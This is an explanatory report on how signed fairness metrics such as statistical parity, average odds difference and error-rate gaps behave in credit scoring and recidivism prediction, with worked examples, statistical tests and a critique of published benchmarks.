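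AIF360 has a setting for this, `pos_label`, but describes it only as the label of the positive class. The default is class 1, which in recidivism data usually means that the person reoffended. If the user also codes Black defendants as 1, the default for the privileged group, the result is −0.21. This looks right only because the two mistakes cancel. The Alan Turing Institute recommends the measure for both criminal risk assessment and loan approval, but gives no rule for telling from its sign which group is disadvantaged.

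#### Two readings of a false positive

Toolkits also disagree about whom a false positive favours. Google Cloud's *Model bias metrics for Agent Platform* uses an invented model that predicts college acceptances:

| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 50 of 60 (83%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 20 of 140 (14%) | 30 of 80 (38%) |

SP is 0.20, the same as for the lenient bank. Google Cloud tells users that a positive difference generally indicates a bias in favour of the group listed first, here California. The difference in TPR is −0.17, which favours Florida. The difference in specificity, the share of unqualified applicants whom the model rejects, is +0.23, which by the same rule favours California.

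AWS interprets its *Specificity difference (SD)* the opposite way. If a lender's model has higher specificity for one group, AWS treats this as bias against that group, because fewer of its members get loans by mistake. On that reading, both of Google Cloud's gaps favour Florida. The two companies do the same arithmetic but make different assumptions about whether a wrongly accepted applicant gains or loses.

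AWS and Google Cloud also make errors in explaining what the signs mean. AWS says a negative specificity difference means more false positives in the favoured group, when it means fewer. Google Cloud also compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives, which is 10/20 for California and 0/30 for Florida, a difference of +0.5. It takes this to mean that the model tends towards false positives for Californians, but all 30 mistakes about Floridians were false positives, compared with 20 of the 30 about Californians. Google Cloud adds that this sign need not indicate bias, because the harm of each error depends on the application.

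### Weighing the two errors

Researchers disagree about whether a wrongly approved loan helps or hurts the borrower. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, write that a loan applicant will be happy to be accepted whether or not the bank's policies support the decision. They say false positives help people in some settings and harm them in others. Kozodoi and colleagues hold that wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals both hurt the applicant, and that a default can do more damage than a refusal.

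The choice between these views can change which group is worse off. With 100 repayers and 100 defaulters in each group, the lenient bank makes 10 wrong refusals and 40 wrong approvals in group 0, compared with 30 and 20 in group 1. The table totals the harm to each group under four assumptions about how harmful each error is.

| Harm of a wrong refusal | Harm of a wrong approval | Total, group 0 | Total, group 1 | Worse off |
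|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 70 | 110 | Group 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 130 | 90 | Group 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| 1 | −1 (a benefit) | −30 | 10 | Group 1 |

The decisions and SP are the same in every row. Group 1 is worse off if a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong approval, and group 0 is worse off if the weights are reversed. The second row fits Kozodoi and colleagues' view that default can be the worse harm. In that row, group 0 is disadvantaged even though it gets more loans, whereas the usual reading of the signed average is that group 1 is disadvantaged.

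Some algebra shows which assumption the signed average makes. Let r be the harm of a wrong refusal and d the harm of a wrong approval. When half of each group would repay, the extra harm to group 1 is proportional to:

d × F − r × T

If r is 1 and d is −1, this equals −(F + T), which is the average odds difference multiplied by −2. The toolkits' interpretation of the sign is therefore correct when a wrong approval does as much good as a wrong refusal does harm. If both errors are equally harmful, the expression becomes F − T, which is twice the signed version of the misprinted formula. Kozodoi and colleagues' premise that both errors are harmful therefore fits the misprint better than the formula they intended.

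Under that premise, a group with a higher FPR and a higher FNR is worse off however the two errors are weighted, but its two gaps offset each other in SP. When F and T have the same sign, the gaps add up, but each group is worse off on one of the errors. For gaps of a given size, SP is therefore largest when the answer to which group is disadvantaged depends on the weights.

Which group is worse off also depends on how many people are exposed to each error. If 90% of each group would repay, then for every 100 applicants from each group, the lenient bank wrongly refuses 9 people and wrongly approves 4 in group 0, compared with 27 and 2 in group 1. If a wrong approval is still three times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the total harm is equivalent to 21 wrong refusals in group 0 and 33 in group 1, so group 1 is worse off again. Group 0 would be worse off only if a wrong approval were more than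 nine times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

COMPAS is less ambiguous from the defendants' point of view, because a mistaken low score usually helps the defendant. Black defendants got more mistaken high scores, which harm them, and fewer mistaken low ones. An analyst who also considers the people a released defendant might harm has to weigh the two errors again.

Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Models in Credit*, suggest giving priority to false positives when a prediction may limit someone's opportunities, as in predicting default or reoffending, and to false negatives when the prediction brings a benefit. In lending, both recommendations protect people who are refused loans they would have repaid. These people are false positives if the model predicts default and false negatives if it predicts repayment. Neither recommendation covers people who get loans they cannot repay.

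### More groups and more outcomes

With three or more groups, a single figure also does not show which groups differ. Fairlearn's function, for example, returns the largest difference but not which groups it lies between. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of groups. Kim and colleagues describe a mortgage study that combined race, sex and ethnicity into 27 groups, which makes 351 pairs, each with an FPR gap and a TPR gap.

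Signed gaps are also harder to interpret when groups overlap. Suppose a bank has 100 repayers in each of four subgroups and wrongly refuses 10 Black men, 30 Black women, 20 white men and 10 white women. It refuses 20% of Black repayers and 15% of white repayers, and 20% of women and 15% of men. Judging by the signed gaps, Black applicants and women seem worse off, and Black women are indeed refused most often. But the bank refuses Black men and white women at half the rate of white men.

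Kim and colleagues studied more than 100,000 Spanish microloans and found that apparent fairness at a high level could conceal greater unfairness in groups defined by combinations of gender, age, marital status, single-parent status and number of children. They drew on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who observed that US courts compared Black women with Black men in race cases and with white women in sex cases, so neither comparison could reveal a disadvantage specific to Black women.

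Many decisions also have more than two outcomes, such as credit tiers or levels of urgency in a hospital. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, extend the worst-case gap to these cases. For each true outcome, they calculate how often each group receives each possible prediction, then report the largest difference between any two groups. With four groups and three outcomes, this is the largest of 54 differences, and the reported figure alone is not enough to tell which one.

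In one test, a model sorted people in census data into three classes: low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income. The largest gap between men and women was 0.33. Practitioners often simplify such problems by testing one class against all the others combined. For the same predictions, this gave a gap of 0.09 for the low-income, low-education class, 0.33 for the low-income, high-education class and 0.18 for high earners. An analyst who checked only the high earners would find the 0.18 gap but miss one almost twice as large.

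Combining classes hides gaps because it ignores confusions between the combined classes. If a model predicts whether students will graduate, stay enrolled or drop out, a test of "graduate" against the rest counts a prediction as correct when the model confuses staying enrolled with dropping out. Grazioso and colleagues ran such a model on four groups, defined by gender and whether the student was international. The largest gap was 0.61, but it was no more than 0.45 in any of the three simplified tests of the same predictions. Grazioso and colleagues point out that a provider could formally meet the EU AI Act's duty to examine bias with a simplified test, because the Act does not specify which outcomes to compare.

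With more outcomes, it is also harder to define which group a gap disadvantages. Equal opportunity protects people who deserve the positive prediction, and Grazioso and colleagues find that it does not extend directly to several classes. With three credit tiers, there are six kinds of mistake, and an analyst needs a weight for each to say which group is disadvantaged.

### What to report instead

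Rivas and Frank conclude that one fairness metric cannot replace a full audit of each group's rates. For two groups, such an audit fits in a small table. If the positive prediction in AWS's worked example is a loan, the table looks like this:

| | Approved, among those who would default | Refused, among those who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured group | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
| Disfavoured group | 5 of 23 (21.7%) | 7 of 27 (25.9%) |

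The table should give the number of people behind each rate, because a rate based on a few dozen cases can differ from another by chance. A reader can calculate SP or any other averaged measure from these four rates, but cannot recover the rates from an SP of 0.15.

The report should then state each gap in words, so that readers don't need to know the order of subtraction or how the classes are coded. Among people who would default, members of the favoured group were 11.6 percentage points more likely to get a loan. Among people who would repay, members of the disfavoured group were 18.8 points less likely to get one.

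An analyst who calls one group disadvantaged should state whom each error affects, whether it helps or harms them, and how much weight it gets. If the weights are uncertain, the analyst can report the ratio between them at which the conclusion changes. For the lenient bank with 90% repayers, the analyst would report that group 1 is worse off unless a wrong approval is more than nine times as harmful as a wrong refusal. Readers can then apply their own view of how much a default harms a borrower.

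With many groups or outcomes, the report may still need to highlight the largest gap, but it should name the two groups, the true outcome and the prediction. In the census example, a reader who sees only the 0.33 cannot tell whether the model performed worse for men or for women.

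## How reliably can the gaps be estimated from data?

The two FPRs in AWS's worked example are calculated from only 30 and 23 people, so a second sample of the same size would almost certainly give a different gap. Taking absolute values adds further error, and the recorded outcomes may be wrong or missing.

### Small groups

An analyst estimates each error rate from only those members of a group who share the same true outcome. If there are n such people and the true error rate is r, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is √(r(1 − r)/n). With 100 repayers and a true FNR of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. About 95% of samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the truth, so the lender's estimate would usually fall between 12% and 28%.

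An estimated gap is noisier than either group's rate because it includes sampling error from both groups. If each group has 100 repayers, the standard error of the FNR gap is 0.057, and a 95% confidence interval extends 0.11 to either side of the measured gap, which is wider than the usual tolerance of ±0.1. Even if the measured gap were zero, the lender would need at least 123 repayers in each group for the interval to fit within that tolerance.

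In AWS's example, the interval for the FPR gap of 11.6 points runs from about −12 to +35, so either group could have the higher rate. The interval for the TPR gap of 18.8 points runs from 1 to 36. The COMPAS estimates are more precise because ProPublica had data on thousands of defendants. The FPR gap is 21.4 ± 3.2 points and the FNR gap is 19.7 ± 3.7 points.

A large data set can still contain very few of the people needed to estimate a group's error rate. Kozodoi and colleagues compare applicants under 25 with older ones in seven sets of credit data, holding out 40% of each set for testing. The table shows the estimated number of young defaulters in each test set, assuming young people default at the overall rate. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for an FPR of 30% in that group.

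| Data set | Applicants | Under 25 | Default rate | Young defaulters in test set | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 19% | 30% | 23 | ±19 points |
| Bene | 3,123 | 12% | 33% | 49 | ±13 |
| Taiwan | 23,531 | 14% | 23% | 303 | ±5 |
| UK | 30,000 | 20% | 4% | 96 | ±9 |
| PAKDD | 50,000 | 11% | 26% | 572 | ±4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 2% | 7% | 84 | ±10 |
| Home Credit | 307,511 | 4% | 8% | 394 | ±5 |

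The Give Me Some Credit data cover 150 times as many applicants as the German data but contain fewer than four times as many young defaulters. In the German test set, one wrongly approved defaulter moves the young group's FPR by more than four percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues train five versions of each model and average the results, but they test all five on the same people, so averaging does not remove this noise.

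### Why absolute gaps are too large on average

Sampling error pushes a signed gap up as often as down, so the errors cancel over many samples. An absolute gap cannot go below zero, so if the true gap is zero, any sampling error makes the estimate larger. If the signed gap has a standard error of 0.04, the absolute gap then averages about 0.03.

Suppose a bank's FPR and FNR are both exactly 20% in each of two groups, and an auditor tests it on 100 repayers and 100 defaulters from each. The classifier satisfies separation perfectly, but the auditor would find:

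| Measure | Average result | Chance of a result beyond 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed average odds difference | 0 | 1% |
| SP | 0.03 | 1% |
| Average absolute odds difference | 0.05 | 2% |
| Worst-case gap | 0.06 | 15% |

Noise most inflates the measures that best protect against cancellation. This inflation matters most when the true gap is small. It is negligible for COMPAS because the gaps are more than ten standard errors from zero.

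Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six measures that summarise disparity across many groups, such as the difference between the highest and lowest rates. They proved that several of these are too high on average, and tested all six in simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups. Every measure overstated the true disparity, and did so by more as the number of groups grew.

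If 5,000 repayers all face a true false negative rate of 20%, the highest and lowest measured group rates differ on average by about 0.9 percentage points with two groups, 5.5 with ten and 18 with fifty. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model treats people less equally by language than by age only because the data record more languages than age bands.

#### Correcting the bias

Lum and colleagues correct the variance of the groups' rates, which measures how spread out the rates are. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the squared standard errors. The analyst can estimate that mean from the data and subtract it, replacing any negative result with zero.

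With two groups, this means subtracting the squared standard error of the gap from the squared gap. Suppose the bank measures an FNR gap of 8 points with a standard error of 5.7. Subtracting about 32 from 64 leaves about 32, and the square root gives a corrected gap of about 5.7 points. If the measured gap were 5 points with the same standard error, the difference would be negative, so the corrected gap would be set to zero.

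A common way to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected figure is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the figure each time and takes the middle 95% of the results. But each redrawn sample contains the noise of the original sample plus new noise from the redrawing. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each recalculated figure as from the original one, which they call the double correction.

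They tested this on simulated data with 100 groups. When every group had the same true rate, intervals without the double correction never contained the true variance of zero, while doubly corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. When the true rates differed, the uncorrected intervals contained the true variance in 10% to 15% of simulations, the singly corrected ones in 60% to 68%, and the doubly corrected ones in 93% to 95%.

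The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the US census income data and compared TPRs across five racial groups and eight age bands. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which suggested clear disparities, but the doubly corrected intervals included it. Only 0.1% of the people in the test set, about 15, were in the oldest band.

The double correction applies to the variance, not to SP or the other averaged gaps. An analyst with two groups can avoid the problem by reporting the signed FPR and TPR gaps with their confidence intervals.

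### Testing whether a gap is real

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as those in the data if the true gaps were zero. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) gives such a test for several fairness criteria, including separation. To test separation, the analyst makes one table for repayers and one for defaulters, each showing how many people in each group the bank approved and refused. The analyst then calculates the expected counts in each table if approval did not depend on group. For every cell, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The result is significant at the 5% level if the sum over both tables exceeds 5.99.

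Squaring prevents the gaps from cancelling. The classifier that had an SP of zero was less accurate for group 1. Out of 100 repayers and 100 defaulters in each group, it approved 90 repayers and 10 defaulters in group 0, but 70 repayers and 30 defaulters in group 1. If approval rates had not depended on group, it would have approved 80 repayers and 20 defaulters in each. The repayer and defaulter tables each contribute 12.5 to the test statistic, so the total is 25, and the test decisively rejects separation.

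#### A passed test is weak evidence

Hurlin and colleagues applied the test to the German credit data, comparing women with men. For six models that did not use gender, they could not reject separation. The p-values (the probability of gaps at least as large as those observed if separation holds) were between 0.17 and 0.92. But the data contain only 109 women who defaulted. If the FPRs are around 40%, a test of the FPR alone would detect a true gap of 10 points only about 40% of the time.

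Five of the six models also passed the tests of independence and sufficiency. Yet 35% of the women defaulted, compared with 28% of the men, and no useful but imperfect model can satisfy all three criteria if the true rates differ. Hurlin and colleagues explain that the impossibility theorems apply to the true distribution, while a test on a finite sample may fail to reject several criteria at once. So the sample was probably too small to detect at least some of the violations.

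They also tested the models on the same people they had used for training, to have enough cases. A model usually makes fewer errors on people it has already seen, so its error rates for new applicants could differ. Their second data set, from Taiwan, was large enough to set aside 8,575 clients for testing. They did not reject separation for any model there, which is stronger evidence, because with that many people the test would usually detect a gap of 10 points.

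Hurlin and colleagues also use their tests to repair models. One decision tree failed the test of independence on the German data, with a p-value of 0.02. When they treated every applicant as having no telephone, the p-value rose to 0.52 and the model ranked applicants almost as well as before. But they tried many such changes and kept those that passed, which makes a pass less informative. A lender that repairs a model this way should therefore test it again on new applicants.

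#### Testing against a tolerance

With enough data, a test can also reject separation because of a gap too small to matter. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, therefore test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor chooses in advance. They declare a violation only if the smallest gap compatible with the data is above the tolerance.

In the COMPAS example, the share of high-risk labels that were correct was higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. At the 90% confidence level, the difference was at least 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to establish a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three.

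The same approach works for error rates. At the 95% level, COMPAS's FPR gap was at least 18.8 points, far above a tolerance of 10. An institution that wants to show that its gap is acceptable needs to show instead that the highest value compatible with the data is below the tolerance, since failing to prove a violation is not enough.

#### Many groups

Testing many groups separately produces false alarms. If 20 groups all have the same error rate and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tang and colleagues use a standard adjustment, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. Their guarantee requires groups that do not overlap, so it would not cover an audit that tested women and Black people separately, because Black women belong to both groups.

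The adjustment makes real violations harder to find. In one simulation with 26 groups of about 38 people each, where half the groups exceeded the tolerance, the strict test detected 19% of the violating groups. A more sensitive version, meant for early warnings, detected 58%, but about 16% of the groups it flagged were false alarms.

For very small groups, even the most extreme results may not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum group size at which its test for independence can detect a disadvantage. If a model refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to find it disadvantaged, even if the model refuses all of them.

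Error rates reach this limit sooner because each uses only part of a group. Suppose a lender refuses 90% of defaulters generally and all 23 young defaulters in the German test set. If the true refusal rate for young defaulters were also 90%, all 23 would be refused by chance about 9% of the time, so the difference would not be significant.

Ferrara and colleagues use an ordinary large-sample test when all the relevant counts are at least 30. For smaller groups they use a Bayesian method. They start by treating all possible rates as equally plausible and update this with the observed counts. They then draw many plausible pairs of rates and take the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as the interval. These intervals are sensible for small groups but often too wide to be conclusive.

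*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that any reliable test of whether some group's gap exceeds a threshold needs a sample that grows in proportion to the number of groups. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 groups. The paper proposes testing the average gap among the worst-treated fraction of groups instead. The sample this requires grows no faster than the square root of the number of groups, which is 32 for 1,024. However, the test can miss a severe gap in one or two groups because it averages that gap with smaller ones.

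### T-tests on cross-validation folds

Some researchers use cross-validation to try to get more from limited data. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, split data from the US National Institute of Justice into 250 parts, or folds. Joshi trained each of four models on 249 folds, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every fold had been the test set. The study then used a t-test to compare the 250 error rates for white people with the 250 for Black people.

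The positive prediction here was that someone would not reoffend. TPRs were 4.2 to 8.8 points higher for white people in all four models, and FPRs were 1.8 to 2.9 points higher in three of them. Joshi reports p-values of zero for all these gaps and concludes that every model violates equalised odds.

This kind of t-test assumes independent measurements, but any two of the training sets share 248 of their 249 folds, so the 250 versions of each model are nearly identical. The variation between folds is a poor guide to how much the gaps would change if Joshi had trained the models on different people, so the p-values overstate the certainty.

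The reported test statistics are also too large for the study's sample size. For a random forest, Joshi reports an accuracy gap of 1.5 percentage points and a test statistic of 28.9, which implies a standard error of 0.05 points. The study reports 250,000 observations. Even if each came from a different person, with half from each group, the standard error would be about 0.18 points, so the statistic is at least three times too large. With fewer people, the discrepancy would be greater.

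The TPR gaps are large enough that they would probably still be significant under a more cautious test. The evidence for the FPR gaps is weaker. The fourth model, a logistic regression, had an FPR 0.1 points higher for Black people, which Joshi describes as statistically significant reverse discrimination. Even if that gap is real, it would matter little. An auditor of a model already in use can avoid the problem with folds by testing the model on people whose data was not used to train it.

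### When the recorded outcome is wrong

More data reduce sampling error but do not correct outcomes that were recorded wrongly. ProPublica counted defendants as reoffenders if the police arrested them again, but police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in each group reoffend, and that a risk score flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of the others in both groups, so separation holds. But the police arrest 90% of reoffenders in group 1 and only 50% in group 0, regardless of their scores. An auditor who relies on arrests counts the undetected reoffenders as innocent, so those the score correctly flagged count as false positives. The measured FPR is 37% in group 0 (275 of 750) and 25% in group 1 (135 of 550), while the measured FNR is still 30% in both.

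An auditor who knows what share of reoffenders the police arrest can easily correct the error. In group 0, 250 arrests at a detection rate of 50% imply 250 undetected reoffenders. The score flags 70% of them, or 175. Removing all 250 from the people recorded as not reoffending leaves 100 false positives among the 500 who did not reoffend, which is the true rate of 20%.

Detection rates are usually unknown, but a plausible range for them still puts bounds on the gap. If the police arrested between 80% and 100% of reoffenders in each of the COMPAS groups, the FPR would be between 35% and 45% for Black defendants and between 18% and 23% for white defendants, so the true gap would be between about 12 and 27 points. It would be smallest if the police missed reoffenders only among Black defendants, and largest if they missed them only among white defendants.

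These bounds assume that everyone the police arrested had committed an offence, and that reoffenders with high and low scores were equally likely to be caught. The second assumption is doubtful, because people with long records tend to get high scores and may also attract more police attention. If they do, the recorded FNRs are too low as well.

Sometimes the prediction affects how carefully anyone checks the outcome. In Amsterdam's test of its welfare model, experts re-investigated only the applications that the model flagged. Any problem that both the model and a caseworker missed therefore counted as a correct decision, which lowered the measured FNR.

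### When nobody sees the outcome

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot observe its FNR. Courts have the same problem with defendants they keep in jail. Researchers call such data selectively labelled, because an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone recorded.

The problem is hard to see in credit data sets because they contain only loans that a lender granted. In such data, a model's FNR is the share it would have refused among past borrowers who repaid. If past lenders held one group to a stricter standard, its borrowers are more reliable than the group as a whole, and the measured gap may not apply to new applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues cite an argument that models trained on such data overestimate the creditworthiness of some groups.

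Without further assumptions, the data only loosely constrain the gap. The bank in the first table approved 72 repayers and refused 24 people in group 0, and approved 45 repayers and refused 45 people in group 1. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, both FNRs are zero. If all of them would have repaid, the FNR is 25% in group 0 and 50% in group 1. The gap could therefore be anywhere from −25 to +50 points, although both FNRs are actually 10%.

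The bank could assume that refused applicants are no more likely to repay than approved ones. This is reasonable for any model that predicts better than chance, but it only narrows the range to between −24 and +45 points.

To get a useful estimate, the bank has to assume more. It could use approved applicants to predict whether refused applicants with similar records would have repaid. This works only if people with the same records repay at the same rate whether or not the bank approved them. It fails if loan officers noticed something that the records omit, such as an applicant's explanation for a missed payment, or if the bank refuses everyone below a threshold, because there are then no similar approved applicants. Hurlin and colleagues point to work by Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) on assessing fairness with selectively labelled data.

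The most reliable method is to lend to a random sample of the refused applicants. If the bank lent to 100 group 1 applicants it would normally refuse, about 11 would repay and 89 would default. Allowing for sampling error, the bank could then narrow the range for the group's FNR from 0–50% to about 5–15%. The defaults would hurt the borrowers as well as the bank.

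## What did credit-scoring experiments find with these measures?

Kozodoi and colleagues used SP to compare eight ways of making credit decisions fairer. Kim and colleagues call the study the most comprehensive benchmark of its kind. Recent papers on fair lending, including *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) and *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), still cite the study's argument for separation. But its results are informative about separation only to the extent that SP measures it.

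### Eight methods on seven sets of loans

The seven data sets cover between 1,000 and 307,511 applicants, and the protected group is again applicants under 25. Kozodoi and colleagues set each method against an unconstrained model that aimed only at profit. The methods work at different stages:

- Reweighing and the disparate impact remover change the training data. Reweighing resamples the data so that age group and repayment are unrelated. The disparate impact remover adjusts each feature until its distribution is the same in both groups, but keeps the order of people within each group.
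- The prejudice remover, adversarial debiasing and the meta fair algorithm change the training. The meta fair algorithm requires a chosen rate, such as the approval rate, to be nearly the same in both groups.
- Reject option classification, Hardt and colleagues' equalised odds method and Platt scaling adjust a finished model. Reject option classification changes only the uncertain cases, approving those from the disadvantaged group and refusing the others. Platt scaling recalibrates the scores separately for each group, which serves sufficiency.

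Kozodoi and colleagues measured profit per euro lent. They assumed that a repaid loan earns the lender about 27 cents per euro. They also assumed that the lender loses nothing in 55% of defaults, the whole loan in 10%, and part of it in the rest, for an average loss of about 27 cents per euro across all defaults. Their other measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which shows how well a score ranks applicants.

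The table gives each method's average change compared with the unconstrained model. A plus sign always means an improvement, so +75% for SP means SP fell by 75%.

| Method | Profit | AUC | Independence (IND) | SP | Sufficiency (SF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −23% | −3% | +66% | +61% | −38% |
| Disparate impact remover | −11% | +1% | +5% | +5% | −20% |
| Prejudice remover | −4% | 0% | +12% | +9% | −202% |
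| Adversarial debiasing | −14% | 0% | +9% | +3% | −148% |
| Meta fair algorithm | −7% | −3% | −7% | −21% | −108% |
| Reject option classification | −31% | −9% | +75% | +75% | −264% |
| Equalised odds method | −60% | −16% | +26% | −11% | −408% |
| Platt scaling | −27% | 0% | −85% | −108% | −85% |

Reject option classification reduced SP the most, to between 0.02 and 0.09 on every data set, but cost the lender 31% of its profit. The prejudice remover cost only 4%, and Kozodoi and colleagues consider it the best compromise between profit and fairness. But it clearly lowered SP on only three of the seven data sets. On the other four, SP stayed about the same or rose.

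The profit figures depend on an unusual lending policy. On the study's assumptions, a lender gains by approving anyone who is more likely than not to repay. But each model approved only about 55% of the UK applicants, 96% of whom repaid, so each must have refused at least 42% of the people who would have repaid. A lender with a more generous cut-off could face quite different costs.

### Why the equalised odds method did badly

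The equalised odds method is designed to make both gaps zero, but on average it increased SP by 11% and cut profit by 60%. Kozodoi and colleagues advise lenders to avoid it.

The 11% is an average of percentage changes, which gives the most weight to data sets where SP started out small. SP rose from 0.09 to 0.19 on the Taiwanese loans and from 0.14 to 0.28 on Give Me Some Credit, but fell from 0.41 to 0.04 on the PAKDD loans. It fell on four of the seven data sets and rose on three. The average SP was 0.17 with the method and 0.22 without it, so by this calculation the method helped. On the PAKDD loans, the method also had a lower SP and a higher profit than reject option classification.

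Small samples alone do not explain the large increases, since the Taiwanese test set contains about 300 young defaulters. The evaluation may have caused them. Approval rates hardly differed between methods (55.42% to 55.44% on the UK loans), which suggests that the evaluation applied a new cut-off to each method's output. The equalised odds method equalises error rates only for its own decisions, so a new cut-off could make them unequal again. The published tables are not detailed enough to confirm this.

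### Why independence and SP agree

Across the models, the separation (SP) and independence (IND) measures had an average rank correlation of 0.95, so a model that did well on one nearly always did well on the other. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that a risk analyst needs only one criterion and recommend separation.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic. If p is the average of the two groups' base rates, and F and T are again the FPR and TPR gaps, then subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives:

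gap in approval rates = p × T + (1 − p) × F + (gap in base rates) × (average TPR − average FPR)

IND is the absolute value of this gap. If the base rates are equal, the last term disappears, and IND becomes the absolute value of p × T + (1 − p) × F. SP is the absolute value of ½T + ½F, so in that case the two measures differ only in the weights they give T and F.

We can estimate how much agreement the formulas produce by themselves. If the FPR and TPR gaps varied independently across models, and by similar amounts, the two weighted sums would still have a correlation, before taking absolute values, of 0.93 if 70% of applicants repaid, as in the German data, and 0.74 if 96% repaid, as in the UK data. The real gaps are not independent. A model that becomes more lenient to young applicants approves more of their repayers and more of their defaulters, which moves both gaps in the same direction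 and brings the measures closer together.

The high correlation does not contradict the theoretical view that fairness criteria exclude one another, although Kozodoi and colleagues write that it does. The theorems behind that view concern models that satisfy two criteria exactly, whereas the correlation means that models closer to satisfying one criterion tend to be closer to satisfying the other.

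The measures can also disagree when base rates differ. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use an invented bank with 6,000 older mortgage applicants, a third of whom repay, and 2,000 younger ones, of whom 10% repay. They compare several classifiers, including these two:

| | Repayers approved, older / younger | Defaulters approved, older / younger | All approved, older / younger | IND | SP |
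|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Equal approval rates | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% | 0 | 0.08 |

An analyst who used SP would choose the classifier with equal error rates, and one who used IND would choose the other.

The benchmark had a similar result on the German and Bene loans, where the equalised odds method had the lowest IND of the nine models but only the third-lowest SP.

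The correlation therefore gives little support to the advice to rely on a single criterion. If SP and IND rank models almost identically, an analyst who chooses the model with the lowest SP is mostly choosing the one with the most equal approval rates, which is the independence criterion that Kozodoi and colleagues reject for lending. Their argument for separation concerns both error rates, so an analyst who accepts it has to look at both gaps.

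### What an SP below 0.2 means

Kozodoi and colleagues also looked for the most profitable model at each level of SP. They found that lenders could bring SP below 0.2 by giving up less than one cent of profit per euro lent, or 4.91% of profit on average. Reducing SP to zero cost more than 35% of profit. They conclude that a lender can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level fairly cheaply.

They describe an SP below 0.2 as a difference in error rates below 0.2, but either gap can be larger because opposite gaps cancel. Even without cancellation, the FPR gap could be almost 40 points if the TPRs were equal. COMPAS has gaps of about 20 points in both error rates and an SP of 0.21, so a slight improvement would bring it below 0.2.

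The target was also easy to reach on some of the data, since the unconstrained models already had an average SP below 0.2 on the German, Taiwanese and Give Me Some Credit loans. Kozodoi and colleagues used test results to pick the best combinations of profit and SP, so the trade-off probably looks better than a lender could achieve, because a lender has to choose its model before it knows whether new applicants will repay. The German test set has about 23 young defaulters, so a very low SP there could easily be luck.

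### Later comparisons

#### Moldovan's two loan books

Moldovan compared 12 methods on the German data and on 21,568 consumer loans from a Romanian bank, again with applicants under 25 as the protected group. Moldovan reports the signed average odds difference and the TPR gap, which together give the FPR gap. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of repayers approved and the share of defaulters refused, and is 0.50 for a model with no predictive power.

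| Data | Method | Average odds difference | TPR gap | FPR gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | None | −0.395 | −0.574 | −0.216 | 0.776 |
| Romanian | Reweighing | −0.026 | −0.148 | +0.096 | 0.764 |
| Romanian | Reject option classification | +0.153 | +0.030 | +0.276 | 0.714 |
| Romanian | Agarwal and colleagues' method | −0.003 | −0.007 | +0.001 | 0.559 |
| German | Adversarial debiasing | +0.071 | −0.039 | +0.181 | 0.681 |

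Reweighing removed most of a very large disparity with little loss of accuracy. Its average odds difference was only −0.026, but the model was still less accurate for young people, refusing a larger share of their repayers and approving a larger share of their defaulters. Adversarial debiasing on the German data passed both of Moldovan's ±0.1 tests despite an FPR gap of 18 points.

The ranking of the two methods depends on the measure. Reweighing does better than reject option classification on the average odds difference but worse on the TPR gap. Its worst-case gap is smaller, at 0.148 compared with 0.276.

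Moldovan was surprised to find three methods that passed all five fairness tests on the Romanian loans, including tests of independence. Their balanced accuracies were between 0.51 and 0.58, so they could barely distinguish repayers from defaulters. A classifier that predicts little better than chance can easily satisfy both separation and independence.

#### Combining two methods

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested whether two fairness methods work better together than one alone. They measured separation with SP, and their paper prints the misprinted version of it. On the German data, they found that a lender could improve separation by about a third while losing less than 2% in accuracy. Combinations that included the equalised odds method had the worst separation, similar to what Kozodoi and colleagues found.

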